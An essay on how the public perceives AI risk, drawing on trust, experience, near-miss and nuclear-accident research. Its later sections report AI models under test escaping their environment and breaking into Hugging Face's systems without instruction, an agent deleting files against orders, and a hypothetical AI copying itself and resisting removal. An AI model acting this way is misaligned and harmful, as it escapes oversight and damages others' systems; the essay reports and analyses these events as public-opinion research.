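People judge the authorities responsible for managing a danger as well as the person who warns them about it. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich had students rate the risks and benefits of a list of technologies and activities, along with their own knowledge of each and their trust in the authorities responsible. For hazards they knew little about, students who trusted the authorities saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Trust made no significant difference for hazards they knew well.

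The likely explanation is that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. A passenger who knows nothing about jet engines can't work out the chance of a crash, but she can assume that competent inspectors have checked the plane. Most people are in the same position with AI.

People's attitudes to a technology might also shape whom they trust. In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined British opinion on GM food and concluded that trust in regulators was more a consequence of people's general attitude to GM food than a cause of it. On that account, people who like a technology think well of everyone connected with it, including its regulators, much as the affect heuristic predicts.

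Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44% of Americans trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become the more doubtful party by February 2026, perhaps because a Republican held the White House. Still, Verasight found that 49% want the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, while 16% would leave the decision to the companies.

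Public trust in regulators presents campaigners with a dilemma. People who think regulators can cope have less reason to worry, while those who think regulators are hopeless may worry more but see no remedy. Frightening messages work better when they come with a remedy. Campaigners might avoid the dilemma by proposing a new independent body, which lets them acknowledge that nobody is in control yet while offering a way to change that. The idea is popular, with 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supporting independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slow development.

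### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often hide their doubts because they expect the public to trust them less if they admit them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with five experiments and 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, either as a single number or with an indication that the number was uncertain. A numerical range only slightly reduced trust in the figure and its source. Vague wording, such as saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more.

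Admitting mistakes seems to be safe too. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, ran two studies with 702 people and found that researchers who criticised their own work seemed more trustworthy than those who didn't. In the second study this was largely because people lowered their trust in researchers who offered no self-criticism. Promising to adopt reforms also improved a researcher's reputation, and rejecting them damaged it.

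Candour also makes sense in the example of the invented warners above. A warner who says "I don't know" when the evidence is thin will warn less often about safe technologies, so her warnings are stronger evidence of danger.

These results may not carry over fully to AI. The range around an unemployment figure comes from a survey, but the range around the chance of an AI catastrophe reflects disagreement among experts, which listeners may take as a sign that nobody knows. An honest estimate can also reassure listeners who expected a higher one, as the argument from expert opinion may have done in the AI Impacts polls.

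## Does using a technology, or being hurt by it, change what people fear?

People can also judge a technology from their own experience rather than from what others tell them. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argues that experience is the stronger influence. People who have suffered bad consequences feel at risk much more readily than people who have read a statistical summary. Most first-hand experience of a product is harmless, though. Drivers sometimes crash or narrowly avoid crashing, but almost every trip ends safely.

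### Learning from uneventful use

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trial. In the study, 100 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, made a series of choices between two options. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see what came up, and then picked one to play for points worth two cents each. The table shows three of the six choices, and each percentage is based on about 25 students.

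| Gamble | Sure alternative | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after trying the buttons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |

Students who had tried the buttons acted as if the rare outcome, good or bad, were less likely than it was. One reason is that they stopped early, typically after about 15 presses, or seven per button, so many saw the rare outcome too seldom or never. In the last choice, 18 of 25 never saw the prize of 32. In the first choice, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Students also gave more weight to recent results, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final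 choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

Psychologists disagree about how much of people's underweighting of rare events is due to sampling. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's view that people see too few rare events in small samples, but argue that people underweight them even beyond that. A warning that gives a statistic can make up for missing observations, but it may not be enough if people also discount what they have seen.

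Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every 100 uses, at random. Someone who uses it 20 times has an 82% chance (0.99 to the 20th power) of never getting one. Of 1,000 such people, about 818 will get no harmful answers, 165 will get one and 17 will get more than one. Judging by their own records, the 818 would put the rate at zero, the 165 would put it at 5%, and nobody would arrive at the true rate of 1%.

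Frequent use corrects this mistake for common faults. After a year of daily use, about 97% of people would have experienced a harm that occurs in 1% of uses. But if the harm occurred once in 100,000 uses, 99.6% of daily users would still not have experienced it after a year. People learn even less from using current technology about a catastrophe that would come from a more capable system than anyone has used yet.

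Never having seen a technology do harm can also lead people to the right decision. Weber's example is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children has an 87% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and tends to recommend the vaccine. Some parents who read the statistic refuse the vaccine. Weber concludes that people worry too little about rare events most of the time and too much just after they happen.

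Users of a product often have both a warning and their own experience to go on. In one experiment, people could accept a sure loss of 1 or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They knew the odds and at first preferred the sure loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they preferred the gamble. If people treat products the same way, a warning about a rare fault may lose its effect within days of normal use.

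### ChatGPT users and what they worry about

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Respondents rated their worry about eight possible outcomes of AI from 1 to 7, including fake recordings that sway an election, the loss of a satisfying job, and robots that become conscious. Average worry was 4.45. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower than people who hadn't, after adjustment for gender, education, trust in science and attitudes to innovation. That difference is a little under 0.2 standard deviations, as estimated from the statistical model's fit.

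Users and non-users differed much more in their enthusiasm. On a seven-point scale, users' support for developing AI was 0.86 points higher, and they were 0.65 points closer to saying that the benefits outweigh the risks. So ChatGPT users want AI more than other people do but are only slightly less worried about it. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found the same mixture, with 77% of respondents enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both.

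The survey by Palm and colleagues can't show that using ChatGPT reassured people, because less worried people may have been more willing to try it. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using it, which would leave the satisfied ones as users, though the survey may have counted anyone who had ever tried it as a user. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) has the same limitation. It analyses a US survey from August 2024, in which users' odds of giving a more optimistic answer about AI's impact were about 1.7 times those of similar non-users.

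Some evidence suggests that attitudes come before use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) matched people surveyed in 2023 with similar people surveyed in 2024 and examined whether greater optimism about AI's effect on society went with greater use. The pattern was consistent with worry keeping people from using AI. But the surveys questioned different people, so the study could not track whether individuals became more optimistic and then started using AI.

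### Following users over time

In April 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned 220 people either to have a short conversation with one or not to (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). Random assignment can separate the effect of using AI from differences between people who use it and people who don't. The conversation changed feelings about the chatbot itself but not about AI in general.

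This experiment is the best evidence that a good first conversation with a chatbot has little effect on people's wider fears. But with about 110 people in each group, it would usually have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 SD, twice the gap that Palm and colleagues found. It also tested one short conversation rather than months of daily use. Such an experiment would be harder to run now that half of Americans have used a chatbot.

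Studies that follow the same people for longer have more mixed results. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed 124 employees of a state transport department before and after they tried Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The employees found it less useful than they had expected, but their trust in it barely changed. In *Tailored to you* (2026), by contrast, people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions found it increasingly useful and felt closer to it. The results may differ because the employees first rated a tool they had only heard about, while the chatbot users first rated one they had just used.

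Other panel studies measured worry more directly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that over three rounds of questions, people came to see AI as more reliable but trusted it less with their data. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people reported becoming more dependent on AI over more than a year, while their positive and negative feelings about it both faded.

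None of these panels seems to have followed a matching group of people who didn't use AI, so the news or habituation could have caused the changes. Still, the results don't suggest that using AI makes people calmer in general. People seem to learn specific things about the tool they use, some reassuring and some not.

### Why worry could rise while use spread

Users are less worried than non-users, but the difference is too small to have much effect on the national average, so worry could still rise as more Americans became users. Even if use caused the whole 0.19 SD gap in the survey by Palm and colleagues, the spread of ChatGPT from nobody in 2021 to 44% of adults in 2026 would have lowered average worry by only about 0.08 SD (0.44 × 0.19). By the rough estimate from Pew's figures, concern rose by about 0.4 SD over the same period. Anything that worried the whole country, such as news coverage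 or warnings from scientists, could easily have outweighed the effect of use.

Opinion of AI also worsened in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared about 1,500 Swiss people surveyed before the launch of ChatGPT with about 1,500 surveyed after it. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in various important decisions about people rose from 23% to 30%. People can oppose these uses of AI while liking their own chatbots.

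Experience seems to carry over poorly from one use of AI to another. Palm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and others in which people who knew AI better were more willing to support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons.

Good experience with a technology may even cause worry. A chatbot that works well reassures people who feared it would make mistakes, but it gives people who fear for their jobs, such as translators, more reason to worry. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found that people who had used AI for four or five years were more anxious about losing their jobs to it than people who had used it for a year or less. Those with six or more years of use were more afraid of a machine revolt than beginners were, although less uneasy about technology in general. This was a single survey, so it can't show that using AI caused these fears.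 People who take AI's power seriously may just have started using it earlier.

Comparing age groups is a poor way to tell whether using a technology changes what people fear. *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried* (2026) takes its title from Pew figures in which 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society, more than in any other age group. But daily chatbot use is higher among people aged 30 to 49 (34%) than among those under 30 (31%).

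### When disaster almost happens

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found in two studies using imagined situations that near misses can make people less likely to protect themselves. In the first, people who read that they had escaped flooding by luck were less likely to buy flood insurance than people who did not read this. In the second, they were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane, even though the researchers told them the probability of damage. People with a professional interest in risk made the same choices as the general public, according to Newswise.

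Escaping harm can be a good reason to worry less. Someone who doesn't know how well her house withstands storms learns a little each time it survives one. But participants in the evacuation study were told the odds, and escaping one storm doesn't change the odds for the next.

How people interpret a near miss also matters. In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, where people conclude that they can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, where they see how close they came to harm. A storm that turns away and leaves no trace tends to reassure people, while one that drops a tree just beside the house makes them more likely to protect themselves next time. Dillon thinks a near miss changes how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is. According to an article by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, most people see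 near misses as false alarms, and safety professionals are almost alone in routinely seeing them as warnings.

Real storms have produced weaker effects than imagined ones. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) telephoned 871 Floridians in flood-prone areas as the hurricane approached in 2019, and questioned 255 of the same households again some months later. The hurricane never made landfall in Florida. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, while concern about the consequences, the perceived chance of a flood and the expected cost did not change significantly. Some of the drop in worry would probably have followed any storm, since people are more anxious when a hurricane is on the way. These results fit the South Carolina study, in which residents largely kept trusting evacuation orders after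 a storm had missed them.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI, but the same event could teach opposite lessons. A lawyer who notices, an hour before a deadline, that a chatbot has invented one of the court cases in her brief may decide that she is good at catching its mistakes, or that she nearly ruined her career. Dillon's work suggests that she is more likely to draw the reassuring conclusion unless somebody makes her think about what would have happened if she hadn't looked.

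### When people have been harmed

Climate researchers have the largest body of evidence on whether harm changes opinion, because storms, heat and floods hit some places and not others. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on the subject and found that the evidence was mixed and the effects were weak at best.

The results depend on whether studies measure experience by people's own reports or by weather records. Of 32 papers that relied on people's own reports of unusual weather, 27 found that those who reported it were also more convinced or more worried about climate change. Studies that used weather records had much less consistent results. A warm week sometimes raised concern slightly, but the effect faded once the weather cooled. The largest study covered 348,500 Americans between 1999 and 2017 and found slightly more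 worry in states with higher average temperatures. Studies that tracked changes in opinion over several years generally found little or no effect of local temperature.

Prior beliefs explain part of the gap between the weather people report and the weather on record. If two neighbours live through the same hot summer, the one who worries about climate change is more likely than the one who dismisses it to remember the summer as abnormal and to tell a researcher so. A survey would then show that reported experience goes with concern, although the concern came first. But Howe and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which people's impressions of the seasons closely matched measured conditions, though their opinions still influenced those impressions.

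Disasters do not have a clear effect either. Most of the British studies that Howe and colleagues reviewed linked floods to greater concern about climate change, but one did not. A flood in Boulder, Colorado, and a drought in the American Midwest had little effect. In four American communities hit by tornadoes or wildfires, living close to the disaster did not predict people's views on climate change, but feeling personally harmed did. Harm may persuade people only when they feel it, or people who already believed in climate change may have been more inclined to see themselves as its victims. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, adds in its summary of an interview with Howe that the effects tend to be on basic awareness.

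### From a small fault to a larger fear

Flood victims have suffered a kind of harm that climate scientists predict will get worse, but the harm done by today's AI is often different in kind from the catastrophes people warn about. Someone who loses money to an AI voice scam has good reason to fear scams. To fear that humans will lose control of AI, she also has to blame the technology rather than the criminal, and then see the larger danger as coming from the same source.

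If the affect heuristic applies here, the feelings left by one nasty experience could make all of AI's risks seem greater without any argument, much as thoughts of arsenic made nanotechnology seem riskier. Some faults also bear directly on the larger fear that AI will escape human control. A person whose AI agent deletes her files after she told it not to has seen a small example of this, and could reasonably wonder what a more powerful agent would do.

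But many faults, such as miscounting the letters in a word, make AI look stupid. A user who has seen dozens of these mistakes may worry more about relying on AI and less about being overpowered by it. People may also keep these concerns separate. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, Sivenas (2025) studied school pupils who used the chatbot in class and encountered its false answers. Doubts about its accuracy were a common theme in interviews with 36 of them. On the questionnaires, the pupils were more anxious about AI taking jobs than about learning to use it, and their attitudes to AI were almost unrelated to their anxiety about it.

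The experiment by Schmidt and colleagues also suggests that people keep their opinion of one chatbot separate from their opinion of AI in general, but its participants had an ordinary conversation and came to no harm. A serious injury might change that, and a written simulation can't show whether it would, even though it can make a harm feel close.

A data breach at an AI company would allow a fairer test. If it exposed some customers and spared others more or less at random, researchers could ask both groups how much they worry about privacy, jobs and loss of human control. If the victims worried more about privacy alone, that would mean they had learned about one fault, whereas more worry about all three would mean the harm had changed how they saw AI as a whole. The researchers would have to identify victims from the company's records, because people who already distrust AI may be more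 likely to believe they were victims.

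## Do real incidents persuade where predictions fail?

Most people learn about serious accidents from the news. Campaigners call an incident a warning shot if it makes a larger harm they fear look more likely without being that harm. Nuclear power offers the best evidence on how real events change opinion, because critics had predicted reactor accidents for years before three famous ones happened, and pollsters had asked about nuclear power before and after each.

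### Three reactor accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down and leaked a little radiation. Before the accident, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll, a regular survey of Americans. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that the lead shrank to 1 point shortly afterwards and grew back to 19 by August. It vanished in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its findings, and stood at 12 points in January 1980.

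Opinions about nuclear safety hardly changed after the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, 64% of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, and 67% did so the week after the accident. Because nobody died, some people thought the accident proved that the emergency systems worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. People who narrowly avoid being flooded divide in much the same way.

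Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their area in 1976 and 60% in April 1979, the month after the Three Mile Island accident. Most of that rise was probably not a response to the accident, because Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and another poll that repeated the Harris question just after the accident got almost the same answer.

Foreign reactions varied too. According to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, opposition rose a good deal in Canada and Sweden but barely changed in Japan and West Germany. In France it fell, if anything, although 76% of the French thought the accident serious or catastrophic.

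The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was the disaster that critics had feared, not a warning shot. In 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) compares the response to all three accidents using polls taken in many countries since 1977. It measures acceptance as the share in favour of nuclear power among people who took a side.

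| Accident | Immediate harm | Countries with data | Median fall in acceptance (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No deaths | 11 | 10.9 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 31 deaths, fallout over much of Europe | 17 | 33.3 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | More than 150,000 people evacuated | 32 | 16.5 |

The countries differ from row to row, so this is a rough comparison. Still, a warning shot with no victims had about a third of the effect of a real disaster.

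After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose in all 11 countries that Hohenemser and Renn (1988) tracked in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*. It rose by about 30 points in Finland and Greece but by only 12 in France and 6 in the United States. A year later, almost half of the increase remained. In Yugoslavia, opposition rose from 42% to 78% within three months and was still 24 points above its original level after a year.

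Over decades, the effect of accidents on public opinion becomes hard to separate from other influences. Langer Research (2011) reports that American support for building more nuclear plants fell from 61% in the mid-1970s to 19% in May 1986. APS's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* argues that Three Mile Island made Americans ambivalent and Chernobyl turned them firmly against nuclear power, with 60% still opposing new plants in 1999. But Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, told IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* that Chernobyl had little effect. In his view, opposition had already grown strongly in the early 1980s, and much of that growth accompanied the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

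American support later recovered, reaching 62% in 2010 on a broader question about using nuclear energy for electricity. It fell to 44% in 2016 and was back at 61% in 2025, according to Gallup figures quoted by Human Progress. Fukushima explains at most part of the drop, since Gallup attributed the 2016 low mainly to cheap oil and gas. In the long run, a technology's usefulness can therefore affect opinion as much as its accidents do.

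### Why did countries react so differently?

Hohenemser and Renn found a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match) between a country's average radiation dose from Chernobyl and the rise in opposition to nuclear power there. A year later it was still 0.79. They concluded that most people had judged the threat fairly accurately. However, a higher dose in Finland doesn't show that Finnish reactors are dangerous, so people may have been reacting more to the harm to themselves than to what the accident revealed about nuclear power. Governments in contaminated countries also restricted milk and vegetables, and those precautions may have alarmed people, as the text about Swiss phone masts did.

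At the same distance from Chernobyl, places where it rained received 15 to 20 times as much radiation as dry ones. This is close to random exposure, which helps to separate the effect of fallout from other differences between places. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, found that voters in Swedish municipalities with heavy fallout were more likely to choose the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. People cannot see or smell caesium, so even those living with the fallout had to learn about it from others. Survey data suggest that opposition to nuclear energy also rose in these municipalities, mainly among people who followed local media closely.

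The number of undecided people also mattered. In *Public responses to Chernobyl*, Ortwin Renn calls this an inoculation effect. People who have already come out in favour of nuclear power may waver after an accident and then return to their old view, while people with no view may use the accident to pick a side and stick to it. Renn points out that after Three Mile Island, opposition rose only briefly in Germany, France and Britain, where few people were undecided, but scepticism lasted in Spain and Italy, where many were. If this applies to AI, an incident could have a lasting effect on the many people who have no firm opinion about catastrophic risk.

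Bauer and colleagues emphasise memory, arguing that people far from an accident interpret it using images and stories that their society already has. In the 11 countries with enough data, the size of the response to Chernobyl predicted the size of the response to Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84). But Italy had the largest fall in support both times, and with so few countries one extreme case can produce much of a correlation. Some countries may also be readier to turn against nuclear power, whatever they remember.

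Whether people think a similar accident could happen at home may also matter. After Chernobyl, about 70% of Americans thought one could happen in the United States. After Fukushima, many Finns sharply distinguished Japanese reactors from their own, but support for nuclear power in Finland still fell. PoliticsHome's *Where was the ‘Fukushima effect’?* reports that researchers expected opposition to nuclear power in Britain to rise after the accident and were surprised when it fell.

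In *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) analysed the best-known survey of the worldwide response, which collected answers from 23,331 people in 41 countries within a month of the accident. Support for nuclear power fell from 51% to 46.5%, but the 51% is based on what people remembered thinking before the accident, and interviewers had already asked them about the accident. Bauer and colleagues think people overstate how far their views have moved when asked afterwards, yet their own polls, which don't rely on memory, show a larger median fall. The two studies cover different countries and questions, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

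### How attention rises and falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle. Experts may worry about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public. People are then briefly enthusiastic about solving it, but gradually realise that a solution would be expensive or would take away something many of them enjoy. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer issue draws the public's attention. After that, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

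Downs thought the cycle had some lasting effects. During the period of enthusiasm, governments may set up agencies and programmes that outlast public interest, and an issue that has held attention before can regain it more easily than one that has never held it can attract it. He also thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and the arrangements that cause it benefit the majority or a powerful few. Several of AI's present harms fit this description, including deepfakes and the loss of particular kinds of jobs.

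The Harris figures after Three Mile Island fit Downs's idea fairly well. Support for nuclear power recovered as the accident left the news and dipped when the commission's findings brought it back. But Downs was describing attention rather than opinion, and people can stop thinking about reactors without starting to like them. Researchers disagree about what happens to opinion. Poortinga (2014) lists three views: that opinion soon rebounds, that accidents change it permanently, and that public vigilance fades over time. The polls after Chernobyl fall between the first two, with about half of the shift in opinion remaining a year later.

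### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human had told them to do this, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The messaging firm Engagious happened to be testing warnings about AI at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. In late July, the script argued that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because the heads of AI companies had warned about them. Conservatives were not convinced. For the next groups, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious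 replaced the company leaders' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident.

Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". In July, participants regarded the future dangers as conjecture, but in August they no longer dismissed them as scaremongering, and many were horrified. Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, though they still preferred specific rules to the general idea of more regulation. The incident was probably persuasive because it gave doubters an example of an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, whereas warnings about catastrophe usually lack a precedent.

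The focus groups don't establish that the incident was responsible, though. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users had not found true of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Nobody randomly assigned participants to a script, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade. Focus groups are also small, and Engagious did not say how many people took part or who paid for the work.

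The purpose of the research also matters, because Engagious wanted a message in favour of safety rules that would appeal to both political sides and rewrote the script between rounds to get one. That process will keep some changes that only seemed to work. Engagious also tested an opposing script in praise of AI, but described it as full of weak arguments. A strong opponent would have told the groups that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that OpenAI had since tightened its controls.

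Two other findings suggest that the incident could have had only a limited effect. Participants in July supported all six policies they were asked about, such as government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Convincing people that catastrophe is plausible may therefore add little support for such laws, though it might make people care more about them. Most participants in August had not heard of the incident, weeks after it became public, whereas 97% of people in France had heard of Three Mile Island.

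Latré and colleagues use "focusing event", a term from political science, for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The Hugging Face incident met this definition only partly at best, because policymakers in Washington heard about it at once but much of the public seems to have missed it.

### Polls before and after July

A poll can show whether the incident changed national opinion only if it asked the same question before and after. Several autumn polls found widespread worry about AI, but these were single readings, and Pew's measure of concern had already been above 50% for most of the previous three years.

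In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac described this as little changed from March, so the poll shows no sign that the incident turned people against AI in general.

But this is weak evidence that the incident had no effect. The question is about daily life, which has little to do with rogue models attacking a company most people have never heard of. A question about losing control of AI would have been a better test. The effect might also be too small to detect. If a quarter of Americans had heard of the incident and it had moved one in ten of them from expecting good to expecting harm, the national share expecting harm would have risen by 2.5 points. With about 1,000 people in each poll, a change of less than about 4 points is hard to tell from chance.

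Other events between March and September could also have affected the figure. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed security officials and bank regulators. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that in June President Trump ordered the government to prepare for attacks that use AI, and that days later the government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for slower progress. If the figure had risen, nobody could have said which of these events was responsible. It didn't rise, so some of them may have cancelled each other out, or none may have had much effect on what people expected for their own lives.

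### Should campaigners count on warning shots?

Kahn and Forlini report that some AI security experts had long expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Several specialists thought the Hugging Face incident might be it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call because no human was involved, nobody intended it and it did real harm. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the British government's AI Security Institute, said people had often dismissed such warnings as science fiction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, doubted that this incident alone would lead to regulation, but thought it and Mythos together made the trend clear to officials.

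There were early signs of a political response. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory safety testing and for companies to disclose security incidents. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed a letter organised by Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as a "major landmark" for those who want a slowdown. Politicians and campaigners who already wanted action seem to have been quickest to respond, so we can't tell from these signs whether the incident won over anyone who had opposed action.

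The Three Mile Island accident left public views about nuclear safety almost unchanged, but it had a larger effect on regulation. American regulators tightened their requirements for training reactor operators and planning for emergencies, which they could do without a public majority against nuclear power. An incident may therefore matter more by influencing regulators than by changing public opinion.

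Other campaigners think it is a mistake to wait for warning shots. If an AI system misbehaves but does little damage, people can call it a minor fault that engineers have fixed, or take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. If it does great damage, the warning has come too late. Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot may also decide, each time, that the latest incident doesn't count. Even a deadly incident could be hard to recognise. If an AI system in charge of hospital equipment killed patients, early reports might blame a power cut or a faulty update, and the public might have lost interest by the time investigators found the cause.

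Reactions to the Hugging Face incident support part of this argument. Within days, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the incident's implications. Others acknowledged the incident but drew different lessons from it. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself, partly because leading American models refused to analyse the attack.

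Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, took the incident as a lesson in how much the US and China depend on each other's AI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need unrestricted open models, while Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict them.

These people weren't necessarily explaining the danger away. The incident involved a Chinese model, a refusal by American ones and a failure of OpenAI's own controls, and a reasonable person could think any of these the most important fact. But this means people can draw different lessons from the same incident, and campaigners who expect the lesson to be obvious may find that somebody else has already explained it differently. Kahn and Forlini add that even OpenAI's confession could double as a boast about how capable its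 models are.

Changes in nuclear policy suggest that preparation matters. Bauer and colleagues note that Germany and Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power in direct response to Fukushima, but they cite research finding that European policies changed only where several conditions had made a country "ripe for change". Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and Fukushima revived a phase-out that the country had agreed on in 2000 and its government had postponed only months before the accident.

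AI incidents will probably be more frequent than reactor accidents, and it is unclear whether repetition would strengthen or weaken their effect. Countries' responses to Fukushima matched their responses to Chernobyl, which suggests that people who take one accident seriously are readier to take the next one seriously. But Dillon's research on near misses suggests that people who keep escaping harm grow more confident. Campaigners and sceptics could make incidents harder to reinterpret by agreeing beforehand on which ones would change their minds, for example an AI system that copies itself to another company's computers and resists removal. Sceptics would then find it awkward to call that event a minor fault, and campaigners would find it awkward to treat every lesser bug as proof.

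## Do changed opinions last, and do they lead to action?

Laws on AI may take years to pass, but most of the experiments described so far measured opinion within minutes of a message. To find out how long an effect lasts, researchers have to question participants again days or months later and see how much of the original difference between the groups remains.

### How fast persuasion fades

The most discouraging result comes from political advertising. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign and randomly chose when his television advertisements would start in each of 18 areas. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the advertisements ran,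 but their effect on opinion a week later was −0.17 points. The heaviest advertising cost less than $5 for each voter it temporarily won over.

Perry's main advertisement showed landscapes and schools while he said how proud he was of Texas, so it told viewers very little. The effects of more informative messages seem to last longer. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, ran 18 survey experiments, most of them repeats of other people's, and re-surveyed the participants about ten days later. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained. Evidence for or against the death penalty kept 93% of its effect, while the effect of describing gun control as a matter of public safety or individual rights had disappeared.

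Coppock explains the difference by treating an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. Suppose a woman's view of AI laws depends on jobs and on new medicines. A message that stresses jobs makes her give them more weight for a while, but the weights drift back as she hears about other things. A message that tells her something new, such as that AI models have broken into another company's computers, adds a consideration that she may keep. Coppock sorted his experiments by how much they relied on new information. Those that relied on it most kept 58% of their effect, the middle group 34% and the rest 18%. He had registered ten of the 18 predictions in advance, which makes the pattern more convincing. If he is right, telling people a new fact about a harm may affect their opinions for longer than mentioning that harm first, which may matter for only a few days.

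*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that newspaper opinion pieces, which are full of arguments, moved readers' views by the equivalent of 10 to 20 percentage points, and that the effect lasted at least a month. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people through five surveys about climate change. Reading three messages persuaded people no more than reading one, but the effect faded more slowly. After eight weeks this advantage had gone, and only 6–8% of people remained persuaded.

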